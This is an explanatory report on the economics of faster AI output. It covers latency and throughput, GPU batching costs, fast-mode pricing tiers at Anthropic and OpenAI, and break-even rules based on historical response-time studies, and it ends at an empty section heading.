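# Faster AI and the Economics of Software, Firms and Work

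## What does it mean for AI to get faster rather than cheaper?

A large language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. By repeating that step many thousands of times, it can answer a question, write software or work through a long task. The companies that run these models sell the output by the token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Andrew Ng estimates in *Why We Need More Compute for Inference* that a token averages three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words.

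Buyers used to compare models mainly on answer quality and price per million tokens. Since early 2026, they have also been able to choose the speed of some of the strongest models. It is still unclear whether speed matters economically, apart from price. The answer matters for how firms make software, which firms prosper and what they pay people.

### Why the output takes time

Gschwind explains in *AI: It's All About Inference Now* that a computer can process all the tokens of the prompt (the user's request) together in a single step because they exist from the start, but the model must produce its answer one token at a time. It computes each token from everything that came before it, so the 500th token depends on the 499th, and extra hardware does not remove that dependence.

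Three measurements follow from this, and people often mix them up. Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. Latency is the time from the request to the finished answer. It includes a wait before the first token, while the request crosses the network, sits in a queue and goes through that first processing step. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a working draft that proposes a common vocabulary for the industry, relates the two in a way that comes down to this:

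latency = time to first token + (number of output tokens − 1) × time per token

Suppose a model takes two seconds to produce its first token. A 100-token reply then takes about 4 seconds at 50 tokens per second and about 2.1 seconds at 750, so a fifteenfold rise in output speed cuts the wait by slightly less than half. On a very long answer, the two seconds are a small share of the total, and the user gets nearly the full fifteenfold gain. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, the fast setting runs the same Claude model, with the same abilities, at up to 2.5 times the output speed, and the benefit is mostly in the tokens after the first.

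Throughput is the total number of tokens a machine produces per second for all its users. A machine that serves 100 people at 50 tokens per second each has a throughput of 5,000. If the same machine served only four people at 750 tokens per second each, its throughput would drop to 3,000, but each person would get an answer far sooner. A machine with high throughput can therefore be slow for each user. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, reports throughput and speed per user separately in its load tests.

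Published speeds still need careful reading because the way they are measured can change. Artificial Analysis has included the wait for the first token in its headline output speed since 3 November 2026, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. The 100-token reply above would score 50 tokens per second on the old measure and about 25 on the new one, with no change in the service.

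### A lower price, more copies, a faster copy

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself. Ng points out that an agent may generate hundreds of thousands of tokens before it shows a user anything, because most of the text goes back into the model as material for the next step. Suppose an agent has to produce 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, in one chain, with each step building on the last. A person would need ten hours to read that at 250 words per minute, the speed Ng assumes. Generating 6 tokens per second is enough for a chatbot whose user reads along, but an agent's user doesn't read most of the text, so the time it takes to generate tokens can hold up the whole job.

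At 50 tokens per second, the chain takes about 67 minutes. At 750, it takes about 4.4 minutes. OpenAI sells speeds close to both. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of roughly 54.

One way the AI behind this chain might improve is by getting cheaper. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for the model in *Claude Fable 5.2*, down from $50 for the previous version. The cut lowers the bill for 200,000 tokens from $10 to $8 but doesn't shorten the wait. Anthropic also sells a faster mode of the same model at a higher price.

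The buyer might instead run more copies. Fifteen copies at 50 tokens per second produce fifteen results after 67 minutes, but they can't produce one result in 4.4 minutes, because no copy can write the middle of a chain before the beginning is written. Running more copies is still very useful to someone who has fifteen separate jobs or wants to keep the best of fifteen attempts at one job.

Or a single copy might run faster. It then produces its first result after 4.4 minutes, and if it keeps working, it too has produced fifteen results by the 67th minute.

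| | First result | Results after 67 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, 50 tokens per second | 67 minutes | 1 |
| One copy, 50 tokens per second, cheaper tokens | 67 minutes | 1 |
| Fifteen copies, 50 tokens per second each | 67 minutes | 15 |
| One copy, 750 tokens per second | 4.4 minutes | 15 |

The fifteen slow copies and the one fast copy complete the same amount of work, but the fast copy's results arrive after 36 minutes on average, while the slow copies' results all arrive after 67. The fast copy can also use each result in its next attempt. The slow copies cannot use one another's results because they all run at the same time.

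### Serial and parallel work

Whether the difference between faster and cheaper AI matters depends on the job. Serial work has steps that must follow one another, so adding workers does not shorten it. Finding a fault in a program is often serial, because the result of one test determines which test to run next. Parallel work, such as translating a thousand unrelated letters, can be divided among many workers, or many copies of a model, and done at the same time.

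Companies are good at doing many tasks at once, but poor at speeding up work whose steps must happen in order. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, says that a corporation can sell coffee in thousands of places at once but could not program an operating system in one minute, however many people it used. In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace (2014) gives the example of looking up a fact. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at the same time would find it only a little sooner than one.

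Grace infers that a single fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well, since it needs no time to divide up the work and pass messages. Grace raises the counterexample that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but doubts that this is a real advantage of numbers, because a fast system could try different approaches one after another. The inference looks right as arithmetic, and the table above is an example, but it leaves out cost. If the fast copy costs much more per token than the slow ones, a buyer with a thousand letters to translate should use the slow ones.

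Price affects demand differently from speed, and economists measure its effect with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If a 1 per cent price cut leads customers to buy 2 per cent more tokens, the elasticity is 2, and they spend more in total than before. Cheaper tokens can also save time on a parallel job, because customers can afford to run more copies of the model at once, but not on a serial job. If every valuable task were parallel, making AI faster would have nearly the same effect as making it cheaper.

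### How much faster could it get?

Today's speeds may be far below the limit. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, starts from a demonstration on chips made by Cerebras, in which a model completed a small task in about 1,500 milliseconds. It then lists ways to go faster. Designers could invent programming languages that say more in fewer tokens. Developers could shorten the model's long internal reasoning, or run several short attempts at once and keep the best. The system could guess a user's likely replies and prepare a response to each while the user is still typing. Engineers could run chips hotter and faster, or build a single model permanently into the circuits. If all of these were combined, Branwen would not be surprised if the task took perhaps 10 milliseconds, 150 times faster than the demonstration. At under 100 milliseconds,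 a computer could write and run a custom program in less time than a message takes to cross a network and return.

Branwen argues that even if AI systems never become much more intelligent than people, they can become much faster, because circuits switch vastly faster than nerve cells and no law of nature ties thinking to the human pace. This is a weaker claim than a prediction that speed will come first. Most people picture advanced AI as something cleverer than a person. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Grace's notes discuss, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already distinguished a mind that does what a human mind does but much faster from a mind that can do intellectual work humans in practice cannot.

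The figure of 10 milliseconds is a guess about what might be possible with enough money and engineering. Nobody has combined the listed improvements, and their speedups may not multiply neatly. Some, such as removing parts of a model, can also make it worse. One of them has since reached the market. In February 2026 the start-up Taalas unveiled a chip with a language model wired into it that delivers about 17,000 tokens per second to each user, about eleven times the rate in Branwen's example. The model is small, though. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, points out that it dates from July 2024, and Taalas itself describes it as aggressively compressed. The chip is therefore good evidence that the hardware can go much faster, but not that the strongest models soon will.

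Branwen doubts that anyone would need complicated programs in milliseconds when tens of milliseconds would do. Competition over speed is an exception. In high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, a trader who is faster by a nanosecond may win most of the trades, so speed helps only if rivals are slower.

### Two positions on what speed is worth

In *The Value of AI's Speed Is Underrated* (2025), Andrew Ng, who has led AI teams at Google and Baidu, argues that businesses overlook the benefit of speed, which he distinguishes from the benefit of lower cost. In his view, a large enough increase in speed changes which things are worth doing, as well as how many get done. In his example, a team that can test 20 ideas a month explores and invents differently from a team that can test one. A lender that approves loans in minutes instead of days can win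 customers who need money quickly. An online ad seller that approves purchases sooner earns its revenue sooner, and its customers can try more ads.

This idea predates fast AI. *Speed matters* (Willison, 2024) quotes the programmer Jamie Brandon, who spent about 100 hours writing a text editor. Brandon estimated that at a tenth of the speed, the project would have taken 20 to 50 weeks and would not have been worth starting. The same reasoning applies to the chain of 200,000 tokens. An eight-hour day fits seven such chains in a row at 50 tokens per second and 108 at 750, if nobody has to stop and read the results. OpenAI describes a similar change among its own researchers, who used to launch a batch of experiments overnight and look at the results in the morning, and who can now fit several rounds into the working day.

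The evidence so far is thin. OpenAI has a product to sell, and its account contains no measurements of what the researchers achieved. Ng offers scenarios, most of which compare AI with a human who takes days. Ordinary AI already cuts days to minutes. Paying extra for the same model to cut an hour to four minutes may not open up new markets in the same way.

The opposing position is that fast AI gives no firm a lasting advantage because every firm can buy it. The clearest statement of this view, though it covers AI in general, is Wingate, Burns and Barney's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, in the MIT Sloan Management Review. They argue that a lasting advantage has to be valuable, unique to one company and hard for others to imitate, and that AI meets only the first condition. Personal computers and the internet also transformed business, but no company today beats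 its rivals by having them. As they put it, "The value that AI unlocks will be unlocked for all." Any remaining advantage has to come from what a company can do that others can't, which they trace to human creativity and relationships. That last claim could become outdated quickly because it relies on limits to what AI can do, but the argument from equal access does not depend on it.

For speed, the argument is strong in the long run but weaker in the short run. When OpenAI opened its 750-token service in August 2026, it was available only to selected customers, so most firms could not buy it. Wingate and colleagues allow that such early access can give firms an advantage, but deny that the advantage lasts.

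The two positions are therefore partly compatible. Speed could change what every software company finds worth building without making any of them richer than its rivals, with customers getting the gain. The positions differ on whether an early lead lasts. A firm that gets fast AI first could turn its temporary lead in speed into a permanent one in customers or data, if latecomers cannot simply buy the same things. But if rivals can copy its products as quickly as it built them, it gains only the profit it earned before they caught up.

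## Why does fast AI output cost more, and how much more?

In December 2026, a million output tokens from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost between $20 and $120, depending on how long the buyer will wait. The model is the same at every price. Part of the price difference pays for hardware, because a machine set up to answer a few people quickly produces far fewer tokens in total. The rest depends on what customers will pay for speed.

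### Why a fast answer ties up the machine

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Most AI companies run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do arithmetic fast but keep the weights in separate memory beside the processor. To produce a token, the GPU has to fetch the weights from that memory and calculate with them. Bandwidth is the rate at which memory delivers data.

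*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) compares two GPUs, the cheaper of which is Nvidia's H100. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, and its processor can do 989 trillion operations per second. A model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes, so fetching all the weights takes about 18 milliseconds. Calculating one token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 60 billion in all, which the processor finishes in about 0.06 milliseconds.

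A GPU processes a whole prompt at once, so one fetch from memory serves every token in it. With a 10,000-token prompt, the fetch still takes 18 milliseconds but the arithmetic takes about 600, so the arithmetic determines the speed. Writing the answer takes a new fetch for every token, which limits one user to 56 tokens per second and leaves the processor idle more than 99 per cent of the time. This difference helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both charge five times as much for output as for input on their best models.

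Batching uses the processor's idle time. While the weights are passing through, the processor can use them to calculate one token for each of many users. Each extra user slows the others a little, because the GPU must also fetch that user's conversation so far. McDougall and Sankaralingam modeled the time to write a token as a fixed part, for fetching the weights, plus a part that grows with the number of users and the length of their prompts. When fitted to timing data for batches of 1 to 64 users, the formula matched almost perfectly.

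Suppose each additional user lengthens the time per token by 1 per cent, and the H100 rents for $2.29 an hour, the rate they use for a single GPU:

| Users sharing the GPU | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Rent per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 | $11.40 |
| 10 | 51 | 510 | $1.24 |
| 100 | 28 | 2,800 | $0.23 |

Cutting the batch from 100 users to 10 makes each answer 1.8 times as fast and 5.5 times as expensive to produce. Cutting it from 10 to 1 adds only 9 per cent to the speed but multiplies the cost by nine. The first increase in speed is therefore fairly cheap, and the cost climbs steeply as the hardware nears its limit. These figures leave out idle hours, staff and profit, and assume rated speeds that real machines don't reach.

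### How far more GPUs can help

To exceed 56 tokens per second, a company can split the weights across several GPUs so that each fetches only its share. The GPUs then have to combine their results many times for every token, and each exchange takes a minimum time no matter how little data it carries.

*Inference economics of language models*, a 2025 study by the AI research institute Epoch AI, found that this delay is a critical bottleneck. The study modeled the time a group of GPUs spends on arithmetic, memory, sending data and fixed delays, then searched for the cheapest way to reach each speed. Without the fixed delays, a company could quadruple its speed for every doubling of the cost per token by adding GPUs, but the delays limit these gains. Epoch AI gives 30 microseconds as the minimum delay for one common exchange between GPUs on an H100 machine. If a model has 80 layers and its GPUs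 combine results twice per layer, the delays add up to 4.8 milliseconds per token, which caps the speed at about 200 tokens per second however many GPUs the company buys.

Epoch AI also derived two rough rules for how fast a company can serve a model. Speed falls with the square root of the model's size, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. Speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. This is why, for years, anyone who wanted quick answers had to accept a smaller and less able model.

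Epoch AI's study counted only the large memory beside the processor, not the much smaller, faster memory on the chip itself, which some of the fastest services now use. Since then, companies have also made GPUs a good deal faster through software.

### Routes to speed

The simplest way to speed up output is to use smaller batches. Anthropic does not publish how its fast mode works, but it describes a configuration that "prioritizes speed over cost efficiency". This is consistent with smaller batches, but the configuration could include other techniques.

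Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it processes a prompt, and keeps those before the first mistake. If it accepts three guesses and adds one token of its own, a single fetch of the weights yields four tokens instead of one. According to Epoch AI, the method can double the speed of a large model without raising its cost or lowering its quality. It probably explains little of the speed premium, since companies have good reason to use it in their standard service too.

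Other companies have built chips that avoid the slow trip to outside memory. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, about as big as a dinner plate. Each has 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip, so the weights never leave it (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). That is too little for a large model, so Cerebras spreads a model's layers across several wafers. Even the 60-gigabyte model above would need two. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster* says an entire model sits on one chip, but Cerebras's own account contradicts this. OpenAI runs GPT-5.6 Sol on these wafers and advertises 750 tokens per second. Cerebras says that is five times the output speed Artificial Analysis reported for Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode.

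The chip company Groq also keeps its models in on-chip memory. McDougall and Sankaralingam cite a $20 billion agreement under which Nvidia licenses Groq's technology. The agreement suggests that Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, sees a market for speed that its ordinary chips do not fully serve.

GPUs have nevertheless kept up better than Epoch AI's rules might suggest. On 1 October 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI previewed its Cerebras service, Nvidia announced in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) that OpenAI was running its largest model on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times the standard speed. OpenAI's engineers credit part of the gain to their own AI models, which they used to improve the software that runs on the chips. The announcement gives no figure in tokens per second. Vercel, which passes requests on to AI providers, reports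 a median of 84 tokens per second for the same model in the slower Fast mode on its *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* page. If Fast mode runs at 2.5 times the standard speed, the standard is about 34 tokens per second, and eight times that is about 270.

Taalas, the start-up that wires a model into the chip, avoids fetching altogether, which is how it reaches 17,000 tokens per second. But the chip can never run a different model. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its best model after eleven weeks, and a company that had wired Astra into silicon would have been left with expensive chips that could run only a superseded model.

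### What the companies charge

Anthropic began selling a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at six times the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed. By May it was charging twice the standard price for the same promised speedup on Opus 4.8. OpenAI settled on the same terms for its Fast mode, then added a quicker tier, Ultrafast. The table lists the output price per million tokens at the faster speed.

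| Model and tier | Sold from | Speed against standard | Speed premium | Output price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast | February 2026 | up to 2.5 times | 6 | no longer sold |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast | May 2026 | up to 2.5 times | 2 | $50, until November |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | July 2026 | up to 2.5 times | 2 | $60, then $40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | August 2026 | up to 14 times | no public price | no public price |
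| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | September 2026 | up to 2.5 times | 2 | $100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | October 2026 | up to 8 times | 6 | $300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | autumn 2026 | – | 6 | $60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | by November 2026 | up to 2.5 times | 2 | $80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast | November 2026 | – | 3, rising to 6 | $120, then $240 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Ultrafast | November 2026 | – | 3, rising to 6 | $30, then $60 |

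OpenAI charged $60 for GPT-5.6 Sol in its *Fast mode for API Customers*, which also guaranteed large business customers more than 80 tokens per second. A later promotion cut the price to $40. OpenAI offers no such speed guarantee for GPT-6 Astra.

The premium applies to the prompt as well as the answer. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens at standard speed and $16 in fast mode, although fast mode mainly speeds up the writing. Switching to fast mode in the middle of a conversation adds a further cost. Providers store the text that a model has already read and charge very little to reuse it, but Anthropic keeps separate stores for the two speeds. Rereading a 200,000-token conversation from the store costs 4 cents at standard speed, but a user who then turns on fast mode for the first time pays $3.20 to have the model read it all again.

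Buyers can also get a discount for waiting. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives both the faster and the discounted prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. The last column shows what the previous section's chain of 200,000 output tokens would cost at those prices, excluding input.

| How soon the buyer wants the answer | Output price per million tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batch, for large jobs that can wait | $20 | $4.00 |
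| Background, within 8 hours | $24 | $4.80 |
| Background, within 2 hours | $28 | $5.60 |
| Standard | $40 | $8.00 |
| Fast | $80 | $16.00 |
| Ultrafast, to 28 February 2027 | $120 | $24.00 |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | $240 | $48.00 |

From March, the fastest service will cost twelve times as much as the slowest for the same output. Buyers can also get speed by choosing a less capable model. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, costs $30 in Ultrafast until the end of February, less than Astra costs at standard speed.

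### How much of the premium is cost?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes what its fast tiers cost to run, and their prices are a poor guide to those costs. OpenAI will double the price of Ultrafast in March but has announced no change to the service. The two companies sell different models but charge the same premium for the same promised speedup, which looks more like price matching than pricing based on cost. The fall in Anthropic's premium from 6x to 2x could reflect cheaper operation, competition or both.

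Economic theory gives a company another reason to sell several speeds. Some customers are in more of a hurry than others, but the company cannot see which, and none of them would volunteer to pay more. McDougall and Sankaralingam, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, worked out how a seller could use the menu of speeds to separate them. (Sankaralingam also works at Nvidia, which makes both GPUs in the study.) They write the value of one task to a buyer as

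value = w × x^α × y^β × (L_max − L)^γ

x and y are the numbers of input and output tokens, and α and β set how much each adds to the value. L is the latency, and L_max is the longest the buyer can wait. The bracket is therefore the time between the answer's arrival and the deadline, and an answer that arrives at the deadline is worth nothing. The exponent γ measures how much that spare time matters to the buyer, and w measures how much the buyer will pay for a given quality of result.

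Suppose two buyers each have a 30-second deadline. The standard tier answers in 20 seconds, leaving 10 to spare, and the fast tier answers in 8, leaving 22. The extra time raises the value of the answer by 8 per cent for a patient buyer with a gamma of 0.10, and by 43 per cent for an impatient one with a gamma of 0.45. If both think the standard answer is worth $1, the seller can charge anything between 8 and 43 cents extra for the fast tier and only the impatient buyer will take it, so neither has to tell the seller how patient they are.

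Newer GPUs strengthen this effect because their advantage is biggest when few users share them. McDougall and Sankaralingam give the example of a newer GPU that is 1.5 times as fast as an older one with one user but only 1.2 times as fast with 64. Impatient buyers do best in small batches, so they also gain most from newer GPUs.

The two researchers simulated a market to see how often buyers would sort themselves this way. One tier ran on H100s and the other on B200s, a newer GPU that costs 1.66 times as much to rent. They varied the deadline from 10 to 100 seconds, how much buyers would pay, and how much the tokens mattered to them, across 105 combinations. In 87 of these, or 83 per cent, the gain from the faster tier rose steadily with impatience, as sorting requires. In most of the other 18, buyers valued the answers so little that the hardware cost exceeded the benefit. When the researchers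 cut hardware costs to an eighth, sorting held in 102 combinations.

Sorting buyers into tiers does not always raise profit, however. For one set of buyers with middling budgets, selling two tiers earned 20 per cent less profit than selling only the better one when the deadline was 10 seconds, 26 per cent more when it was 30 seconds, and 66 per cent more when it was 100 seconds. When buyers would pay ten times as much, the gain almost disappeared, because it was then profitable to put everybody on the faster machine. Tiers add to profit when the hardware costs a substantial share of what the answer is worth. McDougall and Sankaralingam therefore expect tiers to matter more as AI becomes an everyday utility with thin margins.

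This market has only one seller, and all its buyers are simulated. The researchers argue that competition would hold down the premiums but still leave buyers a choice of speeds. This fits what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, when the premium for fast mode fell to a factor of two and the number of tiers grew. The model also leaves out queues and hardware shortages, which matter a good deal at present.

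### Cheaper tasks, stable prices at the top

The speed premium multiplies a standard price that is falling, though much faster for some models than for others. OpenAI's three cheaper lines each lost half or more of their price per output token in a few months. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* set the price of the small Luna model at $1.20 per million output tokens from 30 July and that of the mid-sized Terra at $12. Their successors, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, cost about $0.50 and $5, assuming that their price for the slower Flex service is half the standard price, as it is for OpenAI's larger models. Sol went from $20 to $10. The price of the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell by only a fifth. It now costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Fable 5.2, according to Willison (2026) in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

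Cost per task has fallen more than price per token, because newer models need fewer tokens for the same job. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached new highs on professional and scientific tests at less than a third of its predecessor's cost per task. A 20 per cent price cut accounts for only a small part of that saving. If output tokens made up the whole bill, Astra would have to use fewer than 42 per cent as many as its predecessor. Long agent jobs also reuse a lot of stored text, and Astra's price for that fell by 60 per cent, so the saving in tokens may be smaller.

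A model that needs fewer tokens also finishes sooner. At the same output speed, 42 per cent of the tokens take 42 per cent of the time, which is about the gain that fast mode offers at double the price. Buyers may therefore get much of the speed gain from one generation to the next without paying extra. The gain does not always appear in practice. Keverenge reports that some early testers of GPT-6.2 saw the model get stuck in unproductive loops or give up too soon, although OpenAI believes some of them missed improvements it made in the last days before launch.

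The cost of a fixed level of ability on those tests fell by more than two thirds in eleven weeks, while the price of the best model's tokens fell by a fifth. The best model's price stays up partly because the model keeps changing, and a buyer in November gets a more capable one than in September. A buyer who needs only last year's ability can switch to a smaller model, which costs less to run because it has fewer weights to fetch, and can choose among more sellers.

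Price competition may also be weaker at the top of the market. Forkast, a trade publication, argued in September that OpenAI deliberately matched Anthropic's prices of $10 and $50 because both companies were preparing to go public and wanted to protect their margins. The article has no inside evidence for this. Both companies have since cut their prices, but again to the same level.

### The limit on capacity

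Faster output also requires more hardware, which is already scarce. In the H100 example, each token takes 5.5 times as much machine time in a batch of ten users as in a batch of a hundred. If a tenth of all tokens moved from the large batches to the small ones, the company would need about 45 per cent more GPUs to produce the same amount of text.

The companies therefore ration their fast tiers. OpenAI promised to open Ultrafast beyond its first customers "as capacity grows". By mid-November, people who paid $200 a month could use it with Sol, but only those who paid $500 could also use it with Astra. If customers increase their Fast traffic too quickly, OpenAI may handle some requests at standard speed and bill them at the standard rate. Its rule of thumb is that, above a million input tokens per minute, traffic should grow by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes.

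Anthropic sets a separate limit on fast requests and rejects those that exceed it or arrive when no fast capacity is left. It also drops the service from older models, withdrawing it from Opus 4.7 in July and Opus 4.8 at the end of November. Discounts for waiting ease the shortage of capacity, since a job that can run at any time in the next eight hours can use machines that would otherwise be idle.

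Demand has also been growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from running their models was at least tripling every year. While fast capacity remains short, a firm may not be able to buy as much as it wants, even at the list price.

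## When is a faster answer worth the extra price?

A buyer gains from a faster answer when something is waiting for it. A person may be sitting at the screen. A team may have until Friday to get something right, so that each hour saved leaves room for another attempt. Or the situation itself may be changing, as when a shop's website is down and losing orders. All of these come under one rule:

pay for speed when hours saved × cost of an hour's wait > extra price

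### The price of an hour

If Claude Fable 5.2 writes 60 tokens per second at standard speed, the earlier chain of 200,000 output tokens takes 56 minutes and costs $8. In fast mode, which Anthropic sells at twice the price for up to 2.5 times the speed, it takes as little as 22 minutes and costs $16. At that speed, the buyer pays an extra $8 to save 33 minutes, or about $14 for each hour saved. Fast mode is worth buying if an hour's wait costs the buyer more than that.

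The cost of each hour saved doesn't depend on the length of the job, because doubling the length doubles both the extra price and the time saved. But it rises with the standard speed. If Fable already wrote 120 tokens per second, fast mode would save half as much time for the same $8, and each hour saved would cost $29.

The price of saving an hour has fallen a long way since February. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, reported that Anthropic's first fast mode raised the output price of Claude Opus 4.6 from $25 to $150 per million tokens, with a 50% discount until 16 February. At full price, and at the same assumed 60 tokens per second, saving an hour cost $45.

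OpenAI charges $300 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra on its Ultrafast tier and $50 at standard speed. Artificial Analysis measured the standard speed at 45 to 47 tokens per second, depending on how much reasoning the user asks for. If the standard speed is 47 and Ultrafast reaches the full eightfold speedup that OpenAI advertises, the 200,000-token chain takes 9 minutes instead of 71 and costs $60 instead of $10, which is about $48 extra per hour saved.

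That figure is approximate. Another Artificial Analysis reading put the standard speed at 54 tokens per second, which raises the price of an hour saved to $56. Vercel's data implies 34 tokens per second, which lowers it to $35. Changing the assumed speedup has a limited effect. If Ultrafast ran only four times as fast as standard, an hour saved would still cost about $56, because a fourfold speedup removes three quarters of the wait.

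A buyer should also compare each tier with the next one down. This table does so for the same chain, taking the advertised speedups as real:

| Model and tier | Time | Price | Cost per hour saved, against standard | Cost per hour saved, against the next slower tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, standard | 56 min | $8 | – | – |
| Fable 5.2, fast | 22 min | $16 | $14 | $14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 71 min | $10 | – | – |
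| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 28 min | $20 | $14 | $14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 9 min | $60 | $48 | $123 |

For someone whose waiting time costs $60 an hour, Ultrafast is a better choice than standard, but Fast is better than both. Going from Fast to Ultrafast saves only another 19 or 20 minutes and costs $40 more.

Agents that use many tools cost more to run than the table suggests, because the model rereads the conversation so far at every step. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and rereads an average of 100,000 stored tokens each time. OpenAI charges $1 per million stored tokens on standard Astra and $6 on Ultrafast, so the rereading costs $10 on standard and $60 on Ultrafast. That $50 difference doubles the extra price of Ultrafast to $100, which also doubles the price of each hour saved.

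For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the March increase will double the price of Ultrafast but raise its surcharge over standard 2.5-fold, from $80 to $200 per million output tokens. The price of an hour saved will also rise 2.5-fold.

### A person stops waiting

Few programmers earn as little as $14 an hour, so fast mode would be worth its price for nearly all of them if they sat idle for the 33 minutes it saves. Programmers seldom sit idle that long, and most would answer email or start another agent. If a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, fast mode pays for itself once about 5 of those 33 minutes would have been wasted. Ultrafast pays for itself once about 30 of the 62 minutes it saves would have been wasted.

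Some waits slow people down by more than the length of the wait. The best-known evidence is a 1982 IBM brief by Doherty and Thadhani. At the time, many people shared one large computer through terminals. A user typed a command, waited for the reply, thought, and typed the next. Designers had aimed for replies within two seconds because they thought users spent the wait planning their next step. Thadhani counted how many of these exchanges programmers completed in an hour at different response times. The last two columns follow from the counts.

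| Computer's response time | Exchanges per hour | Seconds per exchange | Seconds taken by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 seconds | 180 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| 2.0 seconds | 208 | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| 1.0 second | 252 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.6 seconds | 279 | 12.9 | 12.3 |
| 0.3 seconds | 371 | 9.7 | 9.4 |

When the computer responded 2.7 seconds faster, each exchange became 10.3 seconds shorter, because the programmers also took 7.6 seconds less. Their output rose by 106 per cent. If they had kept their old pace, it would have risen by only 16 per cent, to 208 exchanges an hour.

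Doherty and Thadhani's explanation is that people plan several actions ahead and hold the sequence in short-term memory. A delay makes them lose the sequence, and they have to work it out again.

Data from the US National Institutes of Health make it less likely that users who get faster replies simply type more commands to do the same work. When the institutes' computer became overloaded and its average response time rose to 4 seconds, a typical session lengthened from 32 to 48 minutes but still contained about 90 exchanges. If each reply came about 3.5 seconds later, the slower replies account for about 5 of the 16 added minutes. Much of the rest could be due to users themselves working more slowly, along with delays to the larger jobs they submitted.

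IBM also timed engineers at four of its laboratories on a complete task, laying out the wiring of a circuit card on screen, under conditions where their speed depended mainly on the computer's response time. Cutting the response time from 0.6 to 0.25 seconds reduced the task from 82 minutes to 66 in one laboratory and from 36 minutes to 23.5 in another.

Doherty and Thadhani then in effect applied the break-even rule. They valued a user's time at $35 an hour, well over $100 in today's money, and calculated that cutting response time from 3 seconds to 0.3 would save each user 4.1 hours in a working day. The institutes estimated that the slowdown was costing $900,000 a month, 15 times the additional cost of a bigger processor. IBM sold bigger processors, so it had a commercial interest in publishing these results.

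Research outside IBM also found that speed helped, but with more conditions. In *System Response Time, Operator Productivity and Job Satisfaction*, Barber and Lucas (1983) studied terminal operators in one organization. As the computer slowed, operators completed fewer transactions and liked their jobs less. They also made fewer errors in total as response times lengthened to 12 seconds, but more beyond that. Part of the drop may reflect the smaller number of transactions. Even after subtracting errors, operators completed more transactions on the faster system. But the penalties that Barber and Lucas call severe began at 12 seconds, a much longer delay than IBM's limit of a fraction of a second.

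In the 1984 review *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers*, Shneiderman concluded that productivity rises as response time falls, but that errors increase when replies come too slowly or too quickly. Users adopt the machine's pace, and at a fast pace they may plan hastily and read with less understanding. Shneiderman conjectured that each user and task has a preferred response time, and that the best speed for novices is slower than for experienced users.

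All these experiments concerned waits of seconds, so applying them to language models takes some care. Shneiderman puts the life of short-term memory at 15 to 30 seconds. GPT-6 Astra can write about 700 tokens in 15 seconds at 47 tokens per second, and about 5,600 at eight times that speed. Ultrafast therefore lets many more replies finish while the user still remembers what the question was for, and the IBM effect could plausibly reappear for those replies. When a wait falls from 56 minutes to 22, the user has lost their train of thought either way, so the gain should be only about the time saved.

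### More rounds before a deadline

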